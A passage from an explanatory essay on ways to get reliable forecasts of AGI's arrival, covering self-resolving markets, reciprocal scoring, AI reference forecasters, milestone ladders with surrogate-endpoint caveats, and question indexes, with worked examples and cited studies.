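multiplied by whatever sum the operator chooses. Take a forecaster who moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 in a market whose final report is 0.6. The payment is 0.6 × 0.223 − 0.4 × 0.182, or about 0.061. If the operator multiplies by $1,000, the forecaster earns $61. The next table shows what other moves from 0.4 would earn:

| New report | If the final report is 0.6 | If the final report is 0.4 | Average, if both are equally likely |
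|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $61 | −$20 | $20 |
| 0.6 | $81 | −$81 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $59 | −$192 | −$67 |
| 0.8 | −$24 | −$382 | −$203 |

In the last column, the final report averages 0.5, and 0.5 is also the most profitable report. In general, forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they expect the final report to be.

An operator can run the same scheme as an ordinary-looking market. Moving the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 then means buying about 405 Yes contracts at an average price of 45 cents. If the final report is 0.6, each contract pays 60 cents, and the trader makes the same $61 profit. These are proportional later-forecast contracts, except that the forecast that settles them comes from inside the market.

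The operator's costs are limited because each forecaster is paid only for the improvement they make. If the market opens at 0.5, the payments total at most $693, however many people take part. With 100 forecasters, that is an average of at most $7 each, so the operator would need a multiplier far above $1,000 to pay for serious research.

Because the market ends at random, forecasters can't know whether they are among the last few. Suppose the operator wants to score about 100 forecasters and pay the last 20 a flat fee. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' design, the market would have a 1 in 120 chance of ending after each report, for an average of 120 reports. Each forecaster would then have about a 15% chance of receiving the flat fee.

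That fee creates a small problem, because someone who repeats the previous report always earns zero under the formula but still has the 15% chance of receiving the fee. If anyone could join, the market might attract many people who do no work. The operator can reduce the temptation by keeping the fee low or by choosing who may enter.

### Why honesty can be the best strategy

A forecaster earns the most by reporting what they expect the final report to be, but the operator wants the forecaster's honest probability of AGI. These are the same number if later forecasters see the honest report and believe it. The last forecaster then knows everything the earlier one knew and more, so the final report equals the earlier one on average (the martingale property).

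The weak point is that a forecaster may gain by deceiving later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the current probability is 0.5, the second forecaster's evidence barely matters, and the first forecaster's private evidence supports either 0.49 or 0.99. If it supports 0.49, an honest report earns almost nothing, because it hardly changes the probability. A false report of 0.99 persuades the second forecaster to report about 0.99 as well, and the first forecaster then earns about 0.64 under the payment formula, or $640 at the scale used above.

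The remedy is to have more forecasters, each with independent evidence, report after the liar and before the market ends, because their evidence gradually outweighs the lie. Nobody's payment should therefore depend on a reference forecaster who reports too soon after them, so the last few forecasters get a flat fee.

How many people this takes depends mostly on how good their evidence is. Suppose each forecaster receives an independent hint that points to either Yes or No and is right a certain percentage of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a forecaster's expectation of the final report can differ from their honest belief, whatever they report. Keeping that difference below one percentage point requires the following numbers:

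| How often each hint is right | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 52% | 1,734 |

These figures are conservative. When a hint can point only to Yes or No, the only believable lie is to claim the opposite hint, which is costly. Another of their results shows that six later forecasters are then enough to make honesty the best strategy at all three levels of accuracy. Real evidence varies more finely, however, and a forecaster who shifts a report by one or two points risks little, so preventing small lies takes more forecasters.

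Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria. If everyone expects the final report to be 50% whatever happens, everyone should report 50%. But the scheme pays only for improvement, so every scored forecaster after the first would then earn nothing, and they would do better by coordinating on honesty. Many earlier schemes lacked this advantage because they paid people for agreeing with one another.

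In theory, a self-resolving market on AGI can also pay forecasters for revealing secret knowledge. In a later-forecast contract, they earn nothing from knowledge that stays secret, such as the hidden funding agreement in the earlier example. In a self-resolving market, someone who knew about the agreement could move the probability from 0.4 to 0.6. If everyone else concluded that this person must know something, the final report would reflect the secret and the person would be paid for revealing it. But this works only if other forecasters can tell secret knowledge from stubborn optimism.

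### Whether the assumptions fit AGI

The proof assumes a common prior, which means that any two forecasters with the same evidence would reach the same probability. Under this assumption, forecasters disagree only because they have seen different evidence, and each learns something from every other forecaster's report. But most disagreement about AGI comes from different readings of the same evidence.

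Without a common prior, forecasters can lose money by reporting honestly. For example, an optimist might put the chance of AGI at 70% when the market stands at 40%. The optimist knows that the other forecasters have heard all the arguments and expects the final report to be 45%. The optimist would therefore expect to lose $129 by honestly reporting 70% and to gain $5 by reporting 45%. The rational choice is to report 45%, so the market measures what forecasters expect other forecasters to say.

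The second assumption is that forecasters' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. Each draw in the urn experiment was separate. But AGI forecasters all react to the same model releases and benchmark scores, so a misleading benchmark misleads everyone. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters. In such a market, many later reports would do little to correct an early mistake.

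Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the usual proof that traders report honestly in ordinary prediction markets needs the same assumption. That is a fair point about incentives. But when an ordinary market settles, people who relied on the misleading benchmark lose money to those who didn't, whereas a self-resolving market might pay the people who relied on it.

The scheme also needs enough informed people. Hundreds of employees at AI companies have useful private evidence about the next year or two, though their employers may forbid them to use it. Probably no one has private evidence about 2040 that is much better than a hint that is right 52% of the time. If so, the cautious limit in the table requires more people than have forecast on some well-known AGI questions.

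McCluskey adds that a self-resolving market is pointless if nobody expects later forecasters to know more, and unnecessary if the answer will soon be obvious. McCluskey considers these markets most useful when evidence builds up but may never settle the question. Whether AGI will arrive by 2036 fits this description for the next several years.

The length of the market therefore matters. If 120 people report within a week, almost no new evidence about AGI can appear before they are paid. The final report then combines what they knew at the start, so it is useful only if they knew different things. A market that accepts a few reports a month for five years would also reward people for anticipating new evidence, but they would wait longer to be paid.

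#### Manipulation and sudden catastrophe

The self-resolving market partly answers McCluskey's objection. If a manipulator moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.9 and the final report is 0.4, the manipulator loses $751 and whoever moves the probability back to 0.4 gains $751. Abramowicz's version lacked this reward for correcting manipulation, though the reward still depends on the last forecaster being honest.

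McCluskey estimates that if M of N participants are manipulators pushing in the same direction, the chance of a distorted result is M/N, the chance that one of them reports last. With 10 manipulators among 200 forecasters, that chance is 5%. McCluskey considers this an important improvement but still a reason for concern.

The estimate may be too low. Manipulators also influence the honest people who report after them, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold showed that arbitrary price changes can last for weeks. Manipulators among the last few to report lose nothing, since they receive the flat fee whatever they report. The scheme also depends on each person reporting only once, so the operator has to keep out fake accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging the reports of several reference forecasters, so that no manipulator could decide the result alone.

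McCluskey thinks people are more likely to be truthful if there is even a very small chance that the real outcome will settle the market. The operator of an AGI market could easily include this chance by paying on the outcome if AGI arrived before the random ending, and on the final report otherwise.

Markets that wait for better-informed forecasters have a different problem. McCluskey would like to see one on whether AI will destroy humanity, but it would be biased against scenarios in which the disaster comes before anyone learns anything new. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of sudden destruction before the market ends, a 10% chance of destruction that becomes obvious in advance, and an 80% chance of survival. The market pays only in the second and third cases. A forecaster who cares only about payments they can spend should therefore report 10/90, or about 11%, although they believe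 the risk is 20%. McCluskey still prefers good incentives for some scenarios to no incentives at all. A market that ends within weeks largely avoids this bias, but forecasters would learn little new in that time.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works with real forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues say testing it is the most important next step, and they describe the evidence on related schemes as limited and mixed.

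### Predicting another group's median

Reciprocal scoring is simpler, and researchers have tested it on a larger scale. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. For AGI, forecasters might predict the other group's median probability that it arrives before 2036.

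Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could answer zero with no effort, while a quick search suggests 100 million and careful modeling suggests 500 million. All three could win by agreeing on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful work, they can match her only by doing careful work themselves. The organizer therefore needs at least one forecaster whose diligence the others trust.

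This argument assumes that careful forecasters all reach the same answer, but the spread of expert opinion shows that they don't on AGI. A diligent forecaster therefore still has to guess which views the careful forecasters in the other group hold.

People might not report their honest beliefs if they expect the other group to be biased. Karger and colleagues, who discuss this among several such problems, answer that forecasters with strong records tend to be well calibrated. This is less reassuring for AI, because Todd's review of recent predictions found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. Someone who knows this and must predict the median of a group of superforecasters will earn more by underestimating progress too.

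Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing by using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help with articles in foreign languages but not with an unreleased AI model, whose developer may have told nobody on either team. In that case, reciprocal scoring is weaker than the self-resolving market, where later forecasters at least see a report based on the secret.

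#### How prizes pull forecasts towards public opinion

Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which a forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, θ, and π(f − f̄)² for missing the average forecast, f̄. The organizer sets π through the size of the prize, while α is how much the forecaster cares about being right. In this model, everyone reports their own evidence honestly, and a larger prize makes them work harder to gather it.

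The honest result depends on forecasters starting with no shared information, so that all values of θ seem equally likely to them. With AGI, they do share information, and the dilution described in the previous section returns. Suppose a forecaster interested only in the truth would give their private evidence a weight of w and the public estimate a weight of 1 − w. Let m be the prize's share of the forecaster's motivation, π/(α + π), and let k be the weight that forecasters end up giving their private evidence. Each person's report combines an estimate of the truth, where private evidence has a weight of w, with an estimate of other people's reports, where it has a weight of only kw. So

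k = (1 − m)w + mkw, which gives k = w(1 − m)/(1 − mw).

If public and private evidence are equally precise, a forecaster who cares only about the truth gives private evidence a weight of 1/2. If the prize matters as much as the truth, the weight falls to 1/3. If the prize matters nine times as much, it falls to 1/11, and the forecasts hardly differ from the public estimate. Larger prizes may therefore buy more research while giving forecasters less reason to report what they find. Organizers can best protect against this by choosing forecasters who care about being right regardless of the prize.

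#### The evidence for reciprocal scoring

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked people on 4 and 5 June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures, and share and oil prices. After excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. They told one group that the five people closest to the actual results would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes went to five people drawn at random.

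The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The first measure uses only each person's central forecast, and the second uses the whole range they gave.

| How the researchers awarded prizes | People | Error of central forecast | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| By closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
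| By closeness to the results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters themselves | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the main measure, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03), but produced about two thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement over the control group. Participants in the two scored groups spent similar time on the task, a median of 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring and 41 under ordinary scoring.

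This is good evidence that people will try to forecast accurately when the payment depends on other forecasters. But the questions resolved in less than four weeks, and most had recent data that anyone could look up. The best way to predict a superforecaster's estimate of the temperature in late June is to estimate the temperature, but predicting a superforecaster's date for AGI may depend more on knowing what superforecasters think about AI.

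The panel's incentives also differed from those in an AGI scheme. The 17 superforecasters competed for a prize based on the actual results, so the reciprocal group was trying to match people who were rewarded for accuracy. If two groups forecast AGI and each is paid for matching the other, neither group's pay is tied to the outcome, even indirectly.

A second study came closer to the AGI case. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies, most of which the government never carried out. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the teams' recommendations held up in hindsight. But nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that was never adopted, so we can't tell from the teams' agreement how accurate their estimates were.

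An organizer must also choose the panel, and past accuracy may not be enough to decide who belongs on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. If the groups disagree about AGI, this record gives an organizer little reason to prefer either as the reference.

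### An AI system as the reference forecaster

An AI forecaster could avoid some of these difficulties. It has no personal ties to the other team, it is available on any date, and an operator can run it many times cheaply. Alexander tried one in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), asking for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and estimated 7%. A second company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

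Such agreement suggests that the choice of forecaster might not matter much, which is useful in a reference, but it can't show that any of the answers is right. The first system's explanation also described the target as extremely hard to reach "without transformative AI acceleration". An AGI market is meant to measure the chance of that acceleration, so an operator can't assume that an AI forecaster has estimated it carefully.

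#### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that on 20 April the superforecasters still led with an index of 70.9, against 67.9 for the best AI system. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

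Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters commercially, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. Those superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews four quarterly comparisons on Metaculus, and teams of professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all of them. It also projects, by simple extrapolation, that single-model bots will overtake the professionals around June 2027.

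Accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. An AI reference only needs to be well enough informed that forecasters do better by working out the truth than by guessing its quirks. It doesn't have to beat the best human forecasters to meet that standard.

#### Circular forecasts

A more serious difficulty is that AI forecasters rely on the forecasts of others. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed 527 ForecastBench entrants as of 11 August. After a correction for the number of tests, none beat the market price it had received, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

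An AI system can sensibly forecast an election by copying a good market price, but doing so makes it useless for settling that market. This is the extreme case of the feedback described in the previous section, and anyone who manipulates the price also changes the settlement.

An operator could withhold all market prices and Metaculus medians from the AI, but this is hard because news articles and blog posts quote them, and older ones may be in its training data. The operator could test for leaks by running the AI on two sets of documents that differ only in the AGI forecasts they mention. If the answer changes much, the AI is still copying those forecasts.

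#### What traders would learn to predict

If the operator solves that problem and announces the model and the instructions in advance, any trader can buy the same forecast for a few dollars before trading. The price will then match the AI's forecast, and traders will have no reason to add information the AI lacks. The operator could learn as much by running the AI without a market.

A market makes more sense if it settles on an AI forecaster that doesn't exist yet, such as the system that leads a named benchmark at the end of 2028. Traders can't run that system today, and it will have two more years of evidence, so they would have to judge what a better-informed forecaster will conclude. That is the purpose of using a reference forecaster. The contract would also need a rule for choosing among several leading systems, since they may disagree about AGI.

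Giving an AI company's product this role carries some risk. A developer that trained its model to be optimistic about AI would raise the settling forecast, whether or not it meant to. Traders could also publish articles written to shift the model's forecast. Taking the median forecast from several companies' systems would help with the first problem but less with the second, because all of them would draw on the same articles.

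*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide platform that would combine human and AI forecasts of the next few decades. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2050 for many years, the platform would pay forecasters in the meantime for their accuracy on nearer indicators and for how their forecasts compared with those of others. The paper calls the second method an "artificial anchor", since nothing else would pull long-range prices towards the truth before 2050. The platform would label such scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. Comparing forecasts could still mislead, because similar systems may make the same mistakes.

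Zhang and colleagues warn that forecasters who rely on related AI models and the same data will share blind spots, and that combining their forecasts would amplify these instead of canceling them out. This would be especially damaging in a self-resolving market, because the proof that forecasters will be honest depends on their having independent evidence. If the errors of 100 AI forecasters had a correlation of 0.9, their average would be barely more accurate than one forecast. Zhang and colleagues would pay extra to forecasters whose errors differ from the rest. But measuring errors requires questions with known answers, so the operator of an AGI scheme would have to measure them on nearer events and hope that the same forecasters' errors also differ on AGI.

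## Choosing milestones that say something about AGI

A milestone ladder doesn't need a reference forecaster, because each contract pays on an event that people can check within a few years. But a milestone can have an accurate price and still have almost no bearing on AGI, so the designer has to choose milestones whose outcomes would change a well-informed person's AGI forecast.

### What a rung is worth

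The designer can start by listing candidate milestones that will settle by the end of 2028. For each one, they estimate the chance that an AI system will reach it in time, the chance of AGI by 2032 if one does, and the chance of AGI by 2032 if none does. They then keep the milestones that should change the AGI estimate most on average.

Suppose AGI by 2032 stands at 40%, and there is an even chance that a system will reach a certain rung. If one does, the estimate rises to 55%. If none does, it falls to 25%. The estimate moves by 0.15 either way, so the rung settles 0.15² = 0.0225 of a variance of 0.24, or about 9% of the uncertainty. In general, let p be today's estimate, r the chance of reaching the rung, a the estimate afterwards if a system reaches it, and b the estimate if none does. The share of uncertainty settled is then

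r(1 − r)(a − b)² / (p(1 − p)).

As with later forecasts, the two estimates must average to today's, so ra + (1 − r)b = p. For example, reaching a rung that had an even chance can't raise the estimate from 40% to 90%.

The next table compares several kinds of rung, all with AGI at 40%:

| Rung | Chance of reaching it | AGI estimate if a system reaches it | AGI estimate if none does | Share of uncertainty settled |
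|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 55% | 25% | 9% |
| Nearly certain | 95% | 42% | 10% | 2% |
| Impressive but irrelevant | 50% | 41% | 39% | 0.04% |
| Long shot | 5% | 95% | 37% | 7% |
| Very informative | 50% | 70% | 10% | 38% |

A nearly certain milestone might be a small improvement on the best score in a popular coding test. Failure would be a shock but is unlikely, so people will probably learn little from the contract's outcome. An AI-generated film that tops the box office would get far more attention, but its success might depend more on audiences than on progress towards AGI.

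The long shot does surprisingly well on this measure, but its price is harder to trust. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that US intelligence forecasting tournaments used questions about events to which experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, where forecasters had room to show skill. They expect methods that improve ordinary forecasts to help less as events become rarer. The 10% to 90% range is a sensible default for a ladder too, especially since tied-up money tends to inflate the price of unlikely events.

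Traders can profit from rungs by knowing about AGI. In the 9% example, a system reaches the rung in 69% of the futures with AGI by 2032 and in 38% of the other futures. A trader who puts AGI at 70% therefore gives the rung a 59% chance and expects to earn 19% by buying it at $0.50. But someone who knows that a laboratory is about to release a model that passes the test can nearly double their money, so the price will mostly reflect what people know about the rung itself.

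### From rung prices to a probability of AGI

The law of total probability turns the price of a rung into an estimate for AGI:

P(AGI) = P(reached) × P(AGI if reached) + P(missed) × P(AGI if missed).

If the price of the rung in the example rises from $0.50 to $0.70, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 25%, or 46%. Someone who thinks the rung is very informative, with estimates of 70% and 10%, would go from 40% to 52% after the same price change. Someone who thinks it is irrelevant would stay at about 40%.

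With several rungs, the sum has a term for each combination of results. It is simplest if every system that reaches a harder rung has also reached the easier ones. Suppose three such rungs trade at $0.80, $0.50 and $0.20:

| Hardest rung reached by the end of 2028 | Chance implied by the prices | Estimate for AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| First | 30% | 25% |
| Second | 30% | 45% |
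| Third | 20% | 85% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 40%. Individually, the three rungs remove 9%, 18% and 21% of the uncertainty, which adds up to 49%. Together, they remove only about 28%, because anyone who learns that a system has reached the third rung already knows it has reached the first two.

A long list of milestones may be little better than a short one if their results are closely related. Suppose a designer collects ten benchmarks that would each settle 9% alone, and each pair of results has a correlation of 0.8. The second benchmark adds about one percentage point to the first, and all ten together settle about 11%. The designer would learn more from one benchmark, one measure of AI's effect on the economy and one test of robots if those three results were less closely related.

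Occasionally, two milestones together remove more uncertainty about AGI than the sum of what each removes alone. Suppose systems have an independent 50% chance of reaching each milestone, and AGI has a 70% chance if they reach both and a 10% chance otherwise. Each milestone alone removes 12% of the uncertainty, but the pair removes 36%. A single contract on reaching both would also remove 36%.

In the same example, the prices of the two rungs aren't enough to calculate the overall chance of AGI, because it also depends on how the rungs are related. If they are independent, the chance is 25%. If systems always reach both or neither, it is 40%, even though each rung still trades at $0.50. A contract on the combination would supply the missing information, but ten rungs have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to trade.

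### The link that nobody is paid to get right

Traders in the ladder can make money by correcting the price of a rung, but not by correcting a wrong belief about how much reaching that rung would raise the chance of AGI. For example, people might think it would raise the chance to 55% when 42% would be more reasonable. The part of the calculation that connects the ladder to AGI is therefore somebody's opinion, not a market price.

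An operator could sell a contract on the link between a milestone and AGI. It would pay $1 if AGI arrives by 2032, and refund everyone if no system reaches the milestone. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects forecasts in this form, on how likely an AI catastrophe is if certain warning signs appear and if they don't. But the contract can't pay until the outcome is known, so traders would still face the long wait that nearer milestones were supposed to avoid.

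*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which develops a market where people can trade on how propositions bear on each other, runs into the same obstacle. It reports that it has no way to settle how relevant one proposition is to another, and that the only possible lead is self-resolving markets. A person can judge the relevance instead, but few people may want to bet on that judgment. Manifold's market on whether the Metaculus test for general AI is too weak depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes the test AGI. It had seven traders and a price of 76%.

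A later-forecast contract could help here by paying according to Metaculus's probability of AGI by 2032, as it stands one month after a system reaches the rung, and refunding everyone if none does. Traders would have a reason to work out how much reaching the rung should change people's minds, and they would know the result by early 2029. They would still be betting on people's opinions, but about a much narrower question.

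### When developers train for the test

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. Counting deaths in a drug trial can take years, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumor size. Statisticians call this a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) set a strict condition for a good one, now called the Prentice criterion after its author. Once researchers know how the surrogate has changed, learning which treatment a patient received should not help them predict the patient's risk any better. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, according to the formal statement of the criterion in *Informed decision‐making*.

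The classic example of a surrogate measure failing comes from heart drugs. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and a new drug made irregular heartbeats less common. But later trials found that the drug significantly increased deaths from heart disease, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes another case, in which fluoride made bones denser but led to more fractures.

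For a ladder, the equivalent of the treatment is whatever developers did to reach the rung. The criterion becomes

P(AGI given the result and how developers got it) = P(AGI given the result).

A benchmark is a poor milestone for AGI if developers can raise the score by training on similar questions without making the system more capable in general. A score reached that way would be weaker evidence of progress toward AGI than the same score reached through general improvement.

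Training for a milestone can make it less informative about AGI. Suppose developers start training for the milestone that settles 9% of the uncertainty about AGI, and half of the futures in which they would have missed it become futures in which they reach it. Nothing else changes, so the chance of AGI is still 40%. The chance of reaching the milestone is now 75%, but reaching it raises the AGI estimate only to 45%, and the milestone settles just 3% of the uncertainty. Anyone still using the old estimates, a 55% chance of AGI if the milestone is reached and 25% if it is missed, would see the milestone's price rise to $0.75 and wrongly conclude that the chance of AGI had risen to 47.5%.

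*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that a surrogate often predicts which patients will do well, but less often predicts which treatments will help them. Similarly, models with higher benchmark scores may be more capable overall, but an effort to raise one score won't necessarily bring AGI closer.

The Prentice criterion is probably too strict to use as a pass mark. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard even in medicine, where researchers can compare a surrogate with the real outcome in trial after trial, which isn't possible for AGI. If nobody is trying to influence a milestone, it only needs to correlate with AGI, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. The criterion is most useful as a warning about milestones that developers have a strong reason to target. A large market could add to that incentive,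 since a developer's employees might bet on a benchmark and then train a model for it.

Designers can choose milestones that are harder to target. A test might use secret questions written after the developers finish training. *Long list of AI questions* warns that benchmark questions, or close variants, may already be in training data. It also suggests forecasting how much computing power the largest training run will use and how much performance a chip will offer per dollar. Memorizing answers can't improve those figures, but spending on computers could keep rising while progress towards AGI stalls.

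### Finding rungs through interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative questions systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but its method would also work for the question of when AGI will arrive.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction, then thought of events that would greatly raise that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030. They chose the best event, described it in more detail, and said how much it would change their estimate. The interviewer repeated this for two later dates, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions. The result is a "conditional tree", in which each event changes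 the probability of what follows.

The researchers turned the ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 questions went on to a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered shorter versions. The researchers later tested two more of the 75 questions, along with popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

They scored each question by the share of entropy that its answer would remove on average. Entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is another measure of uncertainty, and usually gives a similar result to variance. The rung that settles 9% of the variance in the earlier example removes 7% of the entropy. Some of the scores were as follows:

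| Question | Origin | Score from superforecasters | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |
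| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Forecasting sites | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 | Forecasting sites | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones, by the superforecasters' estimates (p = 0.025). This is encouraging for the method, but those questions scored only about 1.2% on average, so each still left nearly all of the uncertainty in place.

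One superforecaster had a large influence on the result. They gave the first question in the table only a 0.5% chance of coming true, but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without it, the ninefold advantage would have been closer to sixfold. The choice of measure also matters for such rare events, since the same answer scores only 5% when measured by the share of variance it settles.

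The experts' scores averaged 5.9% for questions about 2050 and 2070, but 0.63% for those about 2030. The superforecasters saw little difference between early and late questions. If the experts are right, and the same is true of AGI, the milestones that settle soonest will often be the least informative.

The two groups also disagreed about which questions mattered. The experts would learn a good deal about extinction from the question on human-machine parity, while the superforecasters would learn almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also measure how far an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. This measure could help identify rungs for an AGI ladder that would bring optimists and skeptics closer together, though a rung can do that without much reducing either side's uncertainty.

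To study overlap, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. The group would be 10.7 times as worried about extinction if all four warning signs appeared, and 0.3 times as worried if none did. These forecasts are the right input for the total-probability calculation, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question.

The links may be unstable. Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, although none of the questions had resolved. Many forecasters also struggled at first to give mutually consistent estimates. Quick screening didn't work well for the experts, who gave their second-highest score among the 2030 questions to one that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the first round. The samples were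 tiny, so the individual rankings deserve little weight. An AGI ladder would need its own interviews and a larger panel.

### Question indexes

Metaculus has a method that takes less work, which is to combine forecasts on several questions into one number. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a scale from −100 to 100. Whoever creates an index chooses the questions, gives each one a weight, and decides whether a Yes should raise or lower the total. Suppose a Yes counts as 100 and a No as −100. A question at 70% then scores 40, and one at 20% scores −60. If the first has three times the weight of the second, the index is their weighted average, 15.

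The first index came from a workshop in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before it did. They discussed and narrowed down the questions, then each distributed ten points among them. Eight questions remained, and two tied for first, one on a law requiring AI companies to follow their safety policies and accept outside audits, and the other on a public list of AI safety incidents.

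Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* therefore measures how well prepared the world would be if AGI arrived in 2030, and its level doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. Metaculus also has a 21-question index of how quickly society is adopting AI. Hickman credits conditional trees as part of the inspiration, but says that the weights in an index can be completely "vibes-based".

An index for the arrival of AGI could weight each rung by a − b, the gap between the two AGI estimates, which would make the index an approximate probability. But adding up the rungs counts any overlap between them twice. If two rungs from the 9% example always happen together and both rise from $0.50 to $0.70, the index rises from 40% to 52% instead of the correct 46%. The workshop participants tried to choose independent questions, which reduces this error.

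One advantage of an index for traders is that it has a definite value once all its questions have resolved, so a contract can pay on it. Such a contract would reward people for predicting how the questions resolve, but a poor choice of weights would not make anyone gain or lose money.

### AGI as a hidden variable

A more ambitious proposal is to treat AGI as something that nobody measures directly but that affects many things people can measure. *Latent variables for prediction markets*, a post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, gives the example of when AI will code better than people. Four markets might track this, based on a benchmark, a programming competition, a declaration by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and whether the number of human software engineers halves. If their average dates are five years apart, the events might follow one another at regular intervals or come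 in almost any order, and you can't tell which from the separate prices.

In the proposed market, traders can bet on the hidden variable or on how strongly each milestone depends on it. The market combines these bets into a probability for every possible combination of milestone results. When the milestones settle, it pays each trader according to how much their bet raised or lowered the probability of the combination that occurred, so nobody has to decide what the hidden variable was.

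For a simple version, suppose the world is either on track for AGI or not, and the market puts the chance that it is at 40%. Each of three milestones has an 80% chance of happening if the world is on track and a 30% chance if it isn't. A trader raises the 40% to 60%, and the operator pays $100 times the change in the logarithm of the pattern's probability:

| Milestones reached | Chance that the world is on track, starting from 40% | Trader's gain or loss |
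|---|---|---|
| Three | 93% | $36 |
| Two | 58% | $14 |
| One | 13% | −$26 |
| None | 2% | −$39 |

The trader can expect to gain about $4 if 60% was the right figure, or lose about $4 if 40% was. The trader gets paid as soon as the three milestones settle, and the market automatically accounts for the overlap between them.

Unlike an ordinary ladder, this lets traders profit from understanding how the milestones relate to one another. But the hidden variable is only what the milestones have in common. If they are all coding tests, it will be closer to coding ability than to AGI. One solution is to include an outcome contract on AGI among the milestones. Traders would then have money at stake on how the other milestones relate to AGI, although they would have to wait for that part of the payout.

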